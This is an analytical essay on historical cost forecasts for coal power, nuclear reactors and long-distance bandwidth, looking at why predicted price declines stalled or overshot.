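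Gordon blames much of this on a change in how manufacturers designed equipment. Before the war, they tested and debugged each generation of machines before designing the next. After the war, under pressure from utilities facing fast-growing demand, they designed each generation before they had operated the previous one, a practice known as "design by extrapolation." Turbine blades cracked and furnaces filled with ash. Boilers that worked at extremely high pressure fell from 63% of new installations in 1970–74 to 6% in 1981–82, mostly because of unexpected maintenance problems. Gordon's telephone interviews with plant managers support this account.

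Manufacturers later solved many of the reliability problems. Breakdowns kept Westinghouse equipment shipped in the late 1960s out of service 9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for equipment shipped in 1980–84. Yet the old price decline didn't resume, so unreliable machines can't be the whole explanation.

Construction costs were a larger factor. The real cost of building a coal plant doubled between 1970 and 1987, and researchers still disagree about why. Pollution rules clearly contributed, but sulfur scrubbers and cooling towers added only about 15% and 6% to the cost of a plant. The rules may also have raised costs indirectly by making plants more complicated and slower to build. Other possible causes include high interest rates and falling productivity in construction. Gordon considers regulation secondary because the technical problems appeared in equipment from the early 1960s, before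 the main pollution law of 1970. His timing argument is convincing about how the decline ended, but less useful for explaining why costs stayed high afterward.

In *Fifteen years later*, Hirsh (2013) calls the end of improvement in power plants "technological stasis." For decades, better plants had let utilities absorb higher costs elsewhere. When the 1973 energy crisis raised fuel prices, utilities could no longer offset the increase and had to charge customers more. Hirsh attributes the stasis to the behavior of executives, engineers and manufacturers as well as to the hardware. According to Blackwell's summary of his 1989 book, a long record of success helped cause the decline, and most managers failed to recognize the technical problem or didn't want to believe it.

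### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Household electricity prices gave almost no warning that their decline would end. They fell 4.3% a year in real terms during the 1960s, when power plants had already stopped becoming more efficient. Gordon's figures, from the postwar national accounts, do show the price decline slowing early, to 1.3% a year between 1948 and 1963 and 0.8% in the following decade, but they look closer to what industrial customers paid than to what households paid. A forecaster would have learned more from power plant efficiency, which had been flat for about ten years by 1970. Even so, Hirsh found many predictions from the 1950s and 1960s that steam temperature, pressure and unit size would keep rising.

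Extending the 1960s trend from 1970 gives a household electricity price of 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1990, in 2000 dollars. The actual price was 9.6 cents, 2.9 times as high, which is close to the typical 20-year error in the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues. The ten-year error was nearly twofold, worse than is typical in those hindcasts. A forecaster with realistic error bars would therefore have expected misses of about this size, but probably not a price rise.

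A long decline in cost is reasonable evidence about the next decade or so, but much weaker evidence about the next century. The 90-year decline in electricity's cost came from several improvements, with new ones taking over as old ones ran out. By 1970 utilities needed another improvement. Many were counting on nuclear power, but it became more expensive.

### The floor under coal power

Even if utilities had kept building cheaper plants, they would still have had to buy coal, whose price has fluctuated for 130 years without a clear trend. McNerney and colleagues suggest that this is because coal is a traded commodity. If coal were clearly going to be much cheaper in a few years, traders could profit by betting on the fall, and their trades would push today's price down until the opportunity disappeared. A predictable decline like that of transistors therefore can't last long in a commodity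 that people can buy, store and sell. Trading can't bring forward improvements in turbines in the same way, because they depend on knowledge that nobody has yet.

To test this, they fitted the coal price to a model in which each year's price depends on the previous year's. The coefficient on the previous price is exactly one in a random walk. They estimated it at 0.956 ± 0.053 and found no significant drift. Statistical tests couldn't rule out a random walk, but this doesn't prove that coal prices follow one, since such tests often fail to detect a slow pull back toward an average. Better mining methods lower the cost of coal, while exhausting the easiest seams raises it, and it may be partly luck that the two have roughly balanced.

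Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total cost of coal power. If everything except the fuel became free and the coal price stayed the same, the total could fall by at most about 60%. More efficient plants would spend less on fuel, but raising average efficiency from 33% to 43%, a large improvement for the industry, would cut the fuel cost by only 23%. The industry can't repeat its original tenfold gain, because plants would have to produce more energy than the coal contains.

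The floor also moves with the price of coal. Between 1968 and 1978, higher coal prices raised the cost of generation by 64%, about half of the total increase. Coal later became cheap again, so it contributes nothing to the rise between 1970 and 2006 in the table above. A forecaster working during either swing could easily have mistaken it for a trend.

McNerney and colleagues expect the same to hold for natural gas, which is even easier to trade. But the floor applies to electricity made by burning fuel, so it doesn't limit solar or wind power. Edison's idea of collecting energy from natural forces would have avoided the floor, though he would still have had to pay for the equipment and the wires.

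### The cost of delivery

American households paid an average of 17.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, while industrial customers paid 8.6 cents. According to the EIA, electricity costs more to distribute to homes, and the industrial price is generally close to the wholesale price. So about half of a household's payment covers things other than wholesale power, mainly the local network. This is approximate because regulators influence how utilities divide shared costs between customers. Generation is still the largest component of the average price.

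If generation became ten times cheaper, the household price of electricity would fall by only about 45%, and even free generation would only halve it. A forecast based on the cost of power plants alone will therefore overstate how much the customer saves.

Delivery also helps explain why household prices kept falling for a decade after power plants stopped becoming more efficient. Between 1960 and 1970, the household price fell by 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 dollars, while the industrial price fell by only 1.6 cents, so nearly two thirds of the household decline came from a narrowing gap between the two prices. According to the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, homes used 2.3 times as much electricity in 1970 as in 1960. This growth spread the cost of the local wires over more kilowatt-hours, which was Insull's strategy applied to the network.

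Those savings depended on rapid growth in electricity use, which ended soon afterward. Hirsh notes that total consumption grew by only about 2% a year from 1973 to 2012. In constant dollars, the gap between household and industrial prices was 3.8 cents in 1973 and 3.6 cents in 2000, and has since widened to nearly 5 cents. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group (2026) found that household prices rose 27% from 2019 to 2024, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 19% for industry. Slides from the National Academies describe transmission and distribution as a growing share of electricity costs over the long term.

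### What the forecasters got right

Insull's prediction about the poorest citizen came true, but decades late. He expected it by 1918, but only about 35% of Americans had electricity at home at the start of the 1920s. The 1940 census found electric lights in 78.7% of occupied homes, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Nearly every American household has electricity today.

Falling generation costs alone did not bring electricity to most farms, where each customer needed far more wire. In 1932, more than 80% of urban homes had electricity, but only 11% of farm homes did. The federal government began subsidizing rural electric cooperatives in 1936, and almost 80% of farms had service by 1950. A forecast based only on Chicago prices would have missed both the delay on farms and the subsidies that ended it.

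People found many uses for electricity where it was available, and American homes used about 500 times as much in 1970 as in 1912. Hirsh credits new appliances with improving living standards and electric motors with raising factory productivity. Gordon considers the falling price of electricity an important source of productivity growth across the economy until the early 1970s, because so many inventions used electricity to replace labor. Forecasters who expected cheap power to change how people lived and worked were right, even though its price never approached zero.

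Electricity has come closer to Steinmetz's vision for some uses than for others. At 2025 prices, running a 10-watt bulb for five hours costs less than a cent, and no host would bill a guest for it. But fully charging the guest's car, if it has a 60-kilowatt-hour battery, costs about $10.

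## Nuclear power: regulation or construction

American utilities expected nuclear power to take over when coal plants stopped getting cheaper. Reactors became several times more expensive instead, and people still disagree about why. Some blame regulators, who kept changing the rules while plants were under construction. If they are right, nuclear power could have been cheap under different rules. Others blame the builders, who struggled to manage huge and unfamiliar projects. The dispute matters for forecasting because legal obstacles can disappear much faster than an industry can learn to build reactors.

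### What Strauss predicted

Strauss told science writers in a 1954 speech that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter." In the same passage, he looked forward to the end of great famines, effortless travel under the sea and much longer lives. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, investigated what Strauss meant.

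Strauss didn't name a power source. Defenders of nuclear power have since argued that he meant fusion, which joins atomic nuclei, rather than fission, which splits them and powers today's reactors. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, made this argument most thoroughly in 1980. It cited Strauss's son, former staff and a biographer, and suggested that Strauss couldn't mention fusion because the government's research on it was still secret.

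Wellock found no support for this in Strauss's papers. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned fission reactors and other current business. A few days later, on the radio program Meet the Press, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles," an old name for fission reactors. He replied that his children and grandchildren would have power too cheap to be metered, like water, and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect and stressed "very." So in the speech he almost certainly meant fission, and he expected results fairly soon. Utilities were starting some of the most expensive reactors in American history when he died in 1974.

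But Strauss told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't indulge in predictions, and that he would offer a few as a private person. The power industry executive mentioned earlier who called his statement a myth was the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating. The trade magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain electricity costs to customers. A former member of Strauss's commission later said that nobody had taken the statement very seriously, and Wellock thinks he was probably right.

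Strauss's phrase therefore expressed one official's hope. The industry's expectations were more modest but still badly wrong about cost.

### The forecasts planners used

In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that the United States would have 5,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40,000 by 1980. The country had about 7,000 megawatts in 1970 and about 52,000 in 1980, so both projections were too low. By 1967 the commission had doubled its figures, which would put the 1980 projection at 80,000 megawatts, more than 50 percent too high. Growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973, and utilities delayed or canceled many of the plants they had ordered.

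The 1962 forecasters underestimated nuclear capacity. Their record looks quite different from that of the utilities, which had to forecast the cost of each plant.

The best evidence on this is the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), a study of 75 plants that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. It uses overnight cost, which excludes financing charges and price rises during construction. The figures below are averages per kilowatt of capacity in 1982 dollars.

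| Construction start | Plants | First estimate | Estimate at 90% completion | Realized cost | Realized cost ÷ first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $583 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $877 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,105 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,773 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,160 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $1,937 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

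*The Uncertain Costs of New Nuclear Reactors* (Bowen, Ochu and Glynn, 2023) reports an average overrun of 207%, well above the 120% in Flyvbjerg's worldwide data. Inflation and interest can't explain the overrun, because it is measured in overnight costs in constant dollars, which exclude both. Utilities underestimated costs even when a plant was nearly finished. For plants begun in 1970–71, the estimates made with 90% of the work complete were still 21% too low.

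The last two rows probably understate the final cost. They include eight plants that were only about 90% complete, for which EIA used the latest estimate as the realized cost. The sample also leaves out plants that utilities had canceled or expected to finish after 1986, and these probably included some of the most troubled projects.

Utilities seem to have expected each cost increase to be the last. In 1974–75 they estimated that a new plant would cost $615 per kilowatt, almost exactly what the plants begun in 1966–67 had actually cost. Those plants took an average of seven and a half years to build, so many of them had only just opened. They had cost 2.1 times their first estimates. Scaling up the new estimate by the same factor would have given about $1,290 per kilowatt, which was still only a little over half of the actual cost because the overruns were getting worse.

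Including financing charges, the cost of a plant rose from about $700 to about $3,100 per kilowatt in eight years. EIA attributed about three quarters of the increase to overnight cost, meaning builders used more labor, materials and equipment for each kilowatt. Construction accounted for about 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so tripling construction costs would raise the total by about 140%.

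### The case against the regulators

Federal rules multiplied while these plants were under construction. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the NRC, issued regulatory guides that described acceptable ways to design and build a reactor. There were 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978, according to the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, whom the think tank IFP quotes in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes, separate backup systems so that one fire couldn't disable both, and shield equipment from flying debris. By an industry estimate, such changes roughly doubled the labor, materials and equipment needed per unit of capacity during the 1970s, and tripled the engineering work.

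A new rule costs far more to meet if it is introduced mid-project. A designer can plan a hole in a beam for a pipe to pass through. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers may have to redesign the piping while other crews wait. Such delays were expensive because a nuclear site could employ up to 5,000 construction workers. Because nobody could define the finished plant in advance, utilities often signed cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a builder's expenses and give it little reason to economize.

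Quality-assurance rules slowed even routine work. When builders at the Diablo Canyon plant in California found two components in each other's way, they had to document the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing before they could move either one. This happened thousands of times. IFP cites an estimate that quality control makes up 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of structural steel.

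Ted Nordhaus puts the case most forcefully in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. The institute, which he co-founded, supports nuclear power. He argues that American costs rose in two steps, each of which followed an overhaul of the rules:

- In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Atomic Energy Commission had to apply a new environmental law in full. Licensing stopped for a year and a half or more while the commission rewrote its procedures. Reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more.
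- In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC imposed hundreds of new requirements, including on plants already under construction. Plants that utilities were building at the time and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long.

The second comparison probably overstates the effect of the accident. Of the plants that utilities began in the early 1970s, the well-run projects were more likely to be finished by 1979. The plants finished after the accident therefore include a disproportionate number of slow, troubled projects, regardless of what the NRC did.

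Costs had also risen substantially before the accident. In the EIA sample, plants begun in 1968–69 cost 70% more than those begun two years earlier, and the later group was finished, on average, by about the end of 1977. Nordhaus argues that the rules of the early 1970s had already pushed costs up. That is plausible, but he estimates that those rules added only 25%, which leaves much of the early increase unexplained.

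Nordhaus also argues that the rules added very little safety. He cites NRC figures showing that people living within 50 miles of Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. IFP also blames regulation for much of the cost, but is more sympathetic to some of the rules. Regulators hadn't considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor near the San Andreas Fault, and experts had thought a meltdown extremely unlikely until one happened. Some of the extra money paid for protection that the cheap plants of the 1960s lacked, so a forecaster can't assume that those plants would have remained acceptable at their original cost.

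### The case against the builders

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of a plant with a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. They included engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, rather than the parts of the plant itself. The reactor design hardly changed over the period.

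They also plotted the overnight costs of 107 American plants against the industry's cumulative capacity. The cost of a plant more than doubled with each doubling of capacity, whereas the cost of solar modules fell by 23% with each doubling. Nuclear costs rose even within each of the four most widely built designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Repeating a reactor design therefore wasn't enough to lower costs, but this isn't a clean test of standardization, because utilities that bought the same reactor often built different plants around it.

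Workers also installed less material per hour. The amount fell by about 14% in construction generally over the period studied, and five to six times as fast in nuclear construction. At two recent projects, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, workers took three to four times as long as industry guidelines assume to install a given amount of steel, and eight to thirteen times as long for concrete.

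A 1980 study of workers at nuclear sites gives some idea of why. In an average week, they lost 11 hours because materials or tools weren't available, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Both sides of the argument cite this study. The rework hours fit the regulation case best, but workers lost more than three times as many to what look like ordinary planning failures. However, good planning is difficult when the design keeps changing.

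The clearest evidence that management mattered comes from EIA. Most utilities hired an outside company to manage construction, but those that managed it themselves had overnight costs about 35% lower, and their costs fell as they gained experience. Among plants managed by outside companies, EIA found no link between the company's experience and the cost. All of these utilities had the same federal regulators, so rules alone can't explain the gap. But the utilities that chose to manage their own projects may have been more capable to begin with.

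Good management wouldn't have kept nuclear power at its 1960s cost. Plants begun in 1974–75 cost $2,346, and a 35% saving would have reduced that to about $1,520, still nearly two and a half times the cost of plants begun eight years earlier. Management helps explain why some plants cost more than others of the same age, but it is a weaker explanation for why nearly all of them became more expensive.

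Utilities also misjudged the savings from larger reactors, much as they did with coal units. EIA calculated that making a plant 25% larger would have cut its cost per kilowatt by 12% if it took no longer to build. But the larger plant took 18% longer, and the extra time was associated with a 22% higher cost, so the net result was a plant about 7% more expensive per kilowatt.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

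Both sides cite the 72% figure from Eash-Gates and colleagues. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, lists it as evidence that changing regulations drove up costs, because engineers and supervisors did much of the work of complying with them. But the figure shows only what utilities paid for, and a supervisor's salary could reflect a new rule, a badly organized site, or both. In 1988, the compilers of the government database behind the figure blamed new safety rules, the owners' reactions to them, rework, inflexible quality requirements and the low morale these caused.

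Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the direct effect of safety rules only for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They attributed roughly 30% of its cost increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site. IFP presents this as a minimum for the effect of regulation on whole plants, which it can't be, because the building's direct costs made up only 3 to 4% of the total. Safety could also account for more than 30% of the building's own cost increase, because Eash-Gates and colleagues counted a design change made partly for safety as research and development. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 design has a steel shell five times as thick as the old one, partly because designers separated the steel from the concrete so that air could cool the reactor in an emergency.

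Nobody can measure the quantity of regulation directly, so EIA's analysts tried two substitutes, a weighted count of rules and the size of the nuclear industry. Both had grown steadily over time, so neither predicted costs better than the date when construction started. The analysts used that date instead and found that overnight costs rose by about 9% a year, with other factors held constant. But the industry's experience also grew every year. If experience lowered costs, then the rules must have raised them by more than 9% a year, and it's impossible to tell from the data how much more.

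Construction time was just as ambiguous. A plant that took 1% longer to build had, on average, a 1.2% higher overnight cost. One utility might fall two years behind because it hired a poor contractor. Meanwhile, the NRC issues new rules, and the utility has to tear out finished work. Another utility might have a good contractor but be delayed two years by new rules, while its idle crews become demoralized and slow. Both projects end up late and expensive, and they look the same in EIA's data. EIA concluded that telling them apart would require a detailed history of each plant, including the reason for each design change.

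### The evidence from other countries

Other countries built reactors under different rules and with different builders, so comparing them might help separate the effects of regulation and construction on cost. In France, one state-owned utility built nearly all of the reactors in a few standard series, while the United States had a mix of owners and suppliers. Arnulf Grubler nevertheless reported in 2010 that French costs had risen as the program grew, which he called "negative learning by doing." Pielke summarizes Grubler's explanation as growing complexity, since each generation of reactors was larger and had more redundant safety systems. Costs rose only modestly among the 34 reactors of the first series, and the larger increases came when the utility moved to a new design.

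Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) objected in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that researchers had concentrated on France and the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all reactors ever built, and found that trends varied widely by country and period. Pielke uses their data for three of the countries below and later Chinese figures for the fourth. The costs are per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

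| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (most begun by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | About $3,500 (begun in 1972) | $1,762–2,061 (begun in 2008–13) |
| China | About $5,180 (begun in 1987) | About $1,300 (most recent domestic design) |

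Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticized the study in the same journal. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, they argued that overnight costs leave out the interest that utilities pay, that the data were selective, and that the study ignored known problems with the French figures. They also objected to including early experimental reactors. Japan's first, for example, had a capacity of only 10 megawatts and cost about $12,400 per kilowatt, so any trend that starts there will show a steep fall. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics were confusing, for example, the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs.

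The objection about experimental reactors is valid, and the table leaves out Japan's. The objection about interest weakens the comparison between countries less. Including interest would raise every figure in the table, but it would probably widen the gap between the United States and the other two countries, because interest adds most to the projects that take longest, and American plants took much longer than Japanese or South Korean ones.

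A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check some of the data. South Korea's utility supplied its own figures without an independent audit, so some experts doubt them, according to IFP. Eash-Gates and colleagues say that independently verified costs are largely missing for China and Japan too.

In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compiled Chinese construction costs from public sources. They found that China's costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s and French costs at least doubled. They warn that differences in exchange rates and inflation make comparisons between countries unreliable. A trend within one country is more reliable, and China's is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear power inevitably gets more expensive.

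They give most of the credit to domestic supply chains. China began by importing French reactors, then learned to make the simpler components itself, and later the safety-critical ones. Some Chinese-made parts cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a larger share of domestic parts were cheaper, but that share grew as the industry gained experience, so the correlation has the same weakness as EIA's construction dates.

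China and South Korea kept their rules stable, which supporters of the regulation case can cite. But both countries also had state-owned developers that built similar plants repeatedly, and China had low-interest government loans and lower wages. McMahon reports in *3 reasons nuclear power plants are more expensive in the west* that MIT researchers interviewed people from failed and successful projects around the world and concluded that project design and construction management mattered much more than regulation. Nordhaus observes that British and French costs rose despite standard designs. Each side can explain away the other's examples because no country has changed only its rules or only its construction practices.

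The falling costs in China and South Korea are also only partly comparable to those of solar modules. Both countries started with expensive imported reactors, so part of the fall came from replacing foreign suppliers, which a country can do only once. South Korea's costs reached a low of $1,690 per kilowatt for reactors begun in 1997 and have since risen slightly. Even that low was well above what American utilities paid in the 1960s. Stable rules and competent builders seem able to stop costs from rising, but there is little evidence that they can keep costs falling for decades.

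### Vogtle and the next American reactors

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only reactors that an American utility has both begun and finished this century. In 2009 they were expected to cost $14 billion. Pielke reports that they ended up costing about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt. The overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, was about $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars. The owners of the similar V.C. Summer project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The Tennessee Valley Authority resumed work on the half-built Watts Bar 2 reactor in 2007 and expected to spend $2.5 billion, but Bowen and colleagues put the final cost at $4.7 billion.

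Vogtle offers evidence for both sides. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of Vogtle's reactor design, the NRC decided that new reactors must withstand the impact of an aircraft. IFP reports that people have blamed the resulting changes for delays and higher costs. But the builders started work with an incomplete design. Few American companies had made nuclear-grade parts in the preceding decades, and about 30,000 workers had to learn nuclear construction on the job. According to a Department of Energy report that Pielke cites, 40 to 80% of components failed their tests at various points. Regulations requiring strict documentation then made each failure more expensive to correct.

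The second of the two reactors cost less than the first and was built more efficiently. Pielke takes this as a sign that costs would fall substantially over a series of ten identical plants. They might, but in most of the standard American designs of the 1970s the first plant was the cheapest, and a single pair of reactors on the same site is weak evidence against that record.

In its 2025 outlook, EIA assumes an overnight cost of $7,821 per kilowatt for a new large reactor, 28% below Vogtle's. That may be reasonable, since the next builder will have a finished design and some experienced suppliers. But utilities in the 1970s also expected their next plants to avoid the problems of earlier ones.

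The rules may become more stable. In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to set clearer limits on when it can require design changes during construction, although Congress hasn't made those limits law. If utilities build several plants of one design under fixed rules, those plants could eventually provide the test that the historical data lack. But the Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* counted 94 reactors in the United States in 2026 and none under construction. China had 112 operating, under construction or approved.

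### How cheap nuclear power could have been

Electricity from American reactors would have been cheaper if costs had stayed near their 1960s level, or even near South Korea's. That doesn't mean it would have been too cheap to meter, regardless of who was to blame for the overruns.

Running the existing American reactors costs about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the industry figures that Pielke cites for 2024. This covers fuel, staff, maintenance and new equipment, but not the original construction. To estimate how much construction adds, suppose that a plant's owner pays 8% of the construction cost each year and runs the plant at 92% of capacity, the American average. Every $1,000 of construction cost per kilowatt of capacity then adds about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

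The table applies this to three cases. The middle case assumes $3,000 per kilowatt, slightly more than South Korea's recent overnight costs in today's money. MIT Climate Portal reports that China, South Korea, India and Russia all build for less than that. For delivery, the table uses the 2025 gap between household and industrial prices, the rough measure described earlier.

| Cents per kilowatt-hour | Vogtle ($15,700 per kilowatt) | Cheap reactor ($3,000 per kilowatt) | Free reactor |
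|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 15.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Running the plant | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Delivery | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Household price | 27.7 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

American households paid an average of 17.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. They would pay about 13% less if all of their electricity came from cheap reactors, and about 30% less if utilities got the reactors for free. Lighter regulation might also reduce the cost of running the plants, which the table holds fixed. But no change in reactor regulation or construction could have removed the cost of delivering electricity.

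The first and second columns still differ by more than 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the historical record doesn't show how much of the difference is due to regulation and how much to construction. Some of it was avoidable, because other countries avoided it and because American utilities that managed their own projects built for about a third less. But a forecaster can't assume that deregulation alone would eliminate the rest. Early cost estimates will probably also be too low for any other technology that people have to assemble on site under safety rules that are still developing. The first few finished projects are a better guide to its cost than the plans for the next one.

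## Bandwidth: cheap capacity and the connection to the home

Bandwidth shows what happens to users and investors when a forecast of falling costs comes true, which nuclear power can't do because reactors never became cheap to build in the United States. The price of carrying data over long distances collapsed around 2000 and has kept falling, much as George Gilder had predicted. But American households still pay a substantial monthly bill for internet access, and many who financed the new cables lost most of their money.

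### Gilder's forecasts

Gilder became famous for a best-selling 1981 economics book, then spent several years teaching himself physics. In a 1993 Wired interview included in Elon University's predictions database, he said fiber optics would make bandwidth "virtually free." He also expected the phone companies' switching networks and the legal system for rationing the airwaves to become almost worthless within ten years.

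He said that in every industrial revolution, one input becomes virtually free compared with what it used to cost, as physical force did when engines replaced muscles. By this definition of free, a large enough fall in cost would prove him right even if users still paid something, but he didn't say how large the fall had to be.

Gilder was more specific in a 1994 Forbes ASAP article, which Elon University also quotes. MCI, a long-distance phone company, was selling corporate customers a connection that carried 2.4 gigabits (billion bits) per second. Gilder wrote that the same money would buy 10 gigabits per second in 1995 and 40 in 1997. He also reported that a British laboratory could send about 700 streams of light down one strand of fiber. At 2.4 gigahertz per stream, a strand would carry about 1,700 gigahertz.

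His later forecasts were bolder. In *Fiber Keeps Its Promise*, Gilder (1997) predicted that total bandwidth would triple every year for 25 years, or grow about 850 billion-fold. *The Madness of King George*, a Wired profile by Rivlin (2002), reports that in 1998 Gilder raised the rate to a doubling every four months, or eightfold a year. By mid-2000 he had lowered it to a doubling every six months. His book *Telecosm*, published that year, was subtitled *How Infinite Bandwidth Will Revolutionize Our World*.

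Gilder did mention the main obstacle, the "last mile" of line between the network and the home. In a 1996 speech, he cautioned that it would probably remain a challenge (Palumbo, 1996, *Gilder sees global "bandwidth economy" over fiber*). He also complained that phone companies were leaving about half of their fiber unused. But his predictions about users made little allowance for either problem. That year, he predicted that within five years online learning would give the poorest children better educational opportunities than suburban prep-school students had.

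### How one strand came to carry so much

An optical fiber is a hair-thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of laser light. The light fades with distance, so early systems needed equipment along the route that converted the pulses into electrical signals, strengthened them and converted them back into light. These electronics limited each fiber to between 2.5 and 10 gigabits per second, although the glass could carry far more.

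Researchers in Britain and at Bell Laboratories found a way to amplify light directly instead of using electronics. They added the metal erbium to a short stretch of fiber and energized it with a cheap laser. One erbium amplifier could strengthen dozens of colors of light at once, while the older equipment needed nine chips for each color.

The new amplifier made wavelength-division multiplexing practical. In this technique, lasers of slightly different colors each send their own stream of data down the same strand, and equipment at the far end separates the streams. An operator can therefore multiply the capacity of an existing cable by changing the equipment attached to it, without digging.

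Rivlin gives Gilder's comparison of two systems. One on sale in 1995 sent 4 colors at 620 megabits (million bits) per second each, and one from 2002 sent 280 colors at 10 gigabits each, an increase of about 1,100-fold in capacity per strand. Gilder also counted improvements such as cables that held more strands, and calculated an 11,000-fold advance, which fits a doubling every six months. The comparison is between the best equipment on the market in each year, but most of the installed network was older.

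His MCI forecast was fairly accurate about capacity. In January 1997, MCI said it was installing equipment that would raise its phone backbone to 40 gigabits per second, starting with a route between Chicago and St. Louis. This matched the forecast's timing, but the upgrade was to MCI's own network rather than the connections it sold.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Many investors also based their forecasts of demand on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, later investigated its origin. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, he wrote that two executives at UUNet, which ran the largest internet backbone, had mostly been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only on their own network. A company can install capacity long before anyone uses it, so their statement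 was weak evidence of demand.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold a year (2^3.65). Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic was in fact roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the claimed rate, compared with about eightfold at the rate they estimated. The table applies the claimed rate to their estimate for December 1996, from *Growth of the Internet* (2001).

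| December | US backbone traffic if it doubled every 100 days (terabytes per month) | Estimated traffic (terabytes per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 19,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 236,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 3,000,000 | 10,000–16,000 |

The claim had some basis, since traffic grew about 90-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, or nearly tenfold a year, as the public discovered the web. People then extrapolated from those two exceptional years.

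Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* considered a similar claim, that traffic had doubled every three months since the end of 1994. At that rate, by the end of 2000 each of the world's internet users would have needed about 1.5 megabits per second of backbone traffic around the clock. Most were using modems with a maximum speed of 0.028 megabits per second, typically for less than an hour a day.

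Coffman and Odlyzko had published their correction in October 1998, in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, before much of the construction. But their estimates relied on scattered evidence, because the public traffic statistics had ended in 1995, when the government stopped running the backbone. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, blames the slow correction partly on providers that wouldn't release their data. In 2000 the head of Level 3, which was building a fiber network, was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months. He said this proved that the supply of fiber couldn't meet demand.

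Many in the industry also thought that users would fill any new capacity almost immediately, but people took years to adopt the new uses that cheap capacity encouraged. In 1998, the network that serves British universities doubled its transatlantic capacity and announced that use of the new link had been "brisk." Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. The Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States that year, and traffic grew faster than usual only briefly.

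### The glut

Around the end of 2001, companies had spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of fiber, and only 5% of it was in use, according to New York Times figures cited in The American Prospect. American companies had taken more than a decade to lay their first 25 million miles.

The 5% figure overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than adding strands to the cable that goes into it, so a sensible builder lays more fiber than it needs at first. But the owners had borrowed money expecting customers to pay for much more of it soon, and wavelength-division multiplexing added to the surplus by letting each lit strand carry as much data as many strands had before.

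Prices fell accordingly. InternetNews' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* reported in 2002 that the price of capacity between major American and European cities had dropped about 70% in each of the past three years. The annual price of a 155-megabit circuit between New York and Los Angeles fell from $1.8 million in 2000 to less than $150,000 in early 2002.

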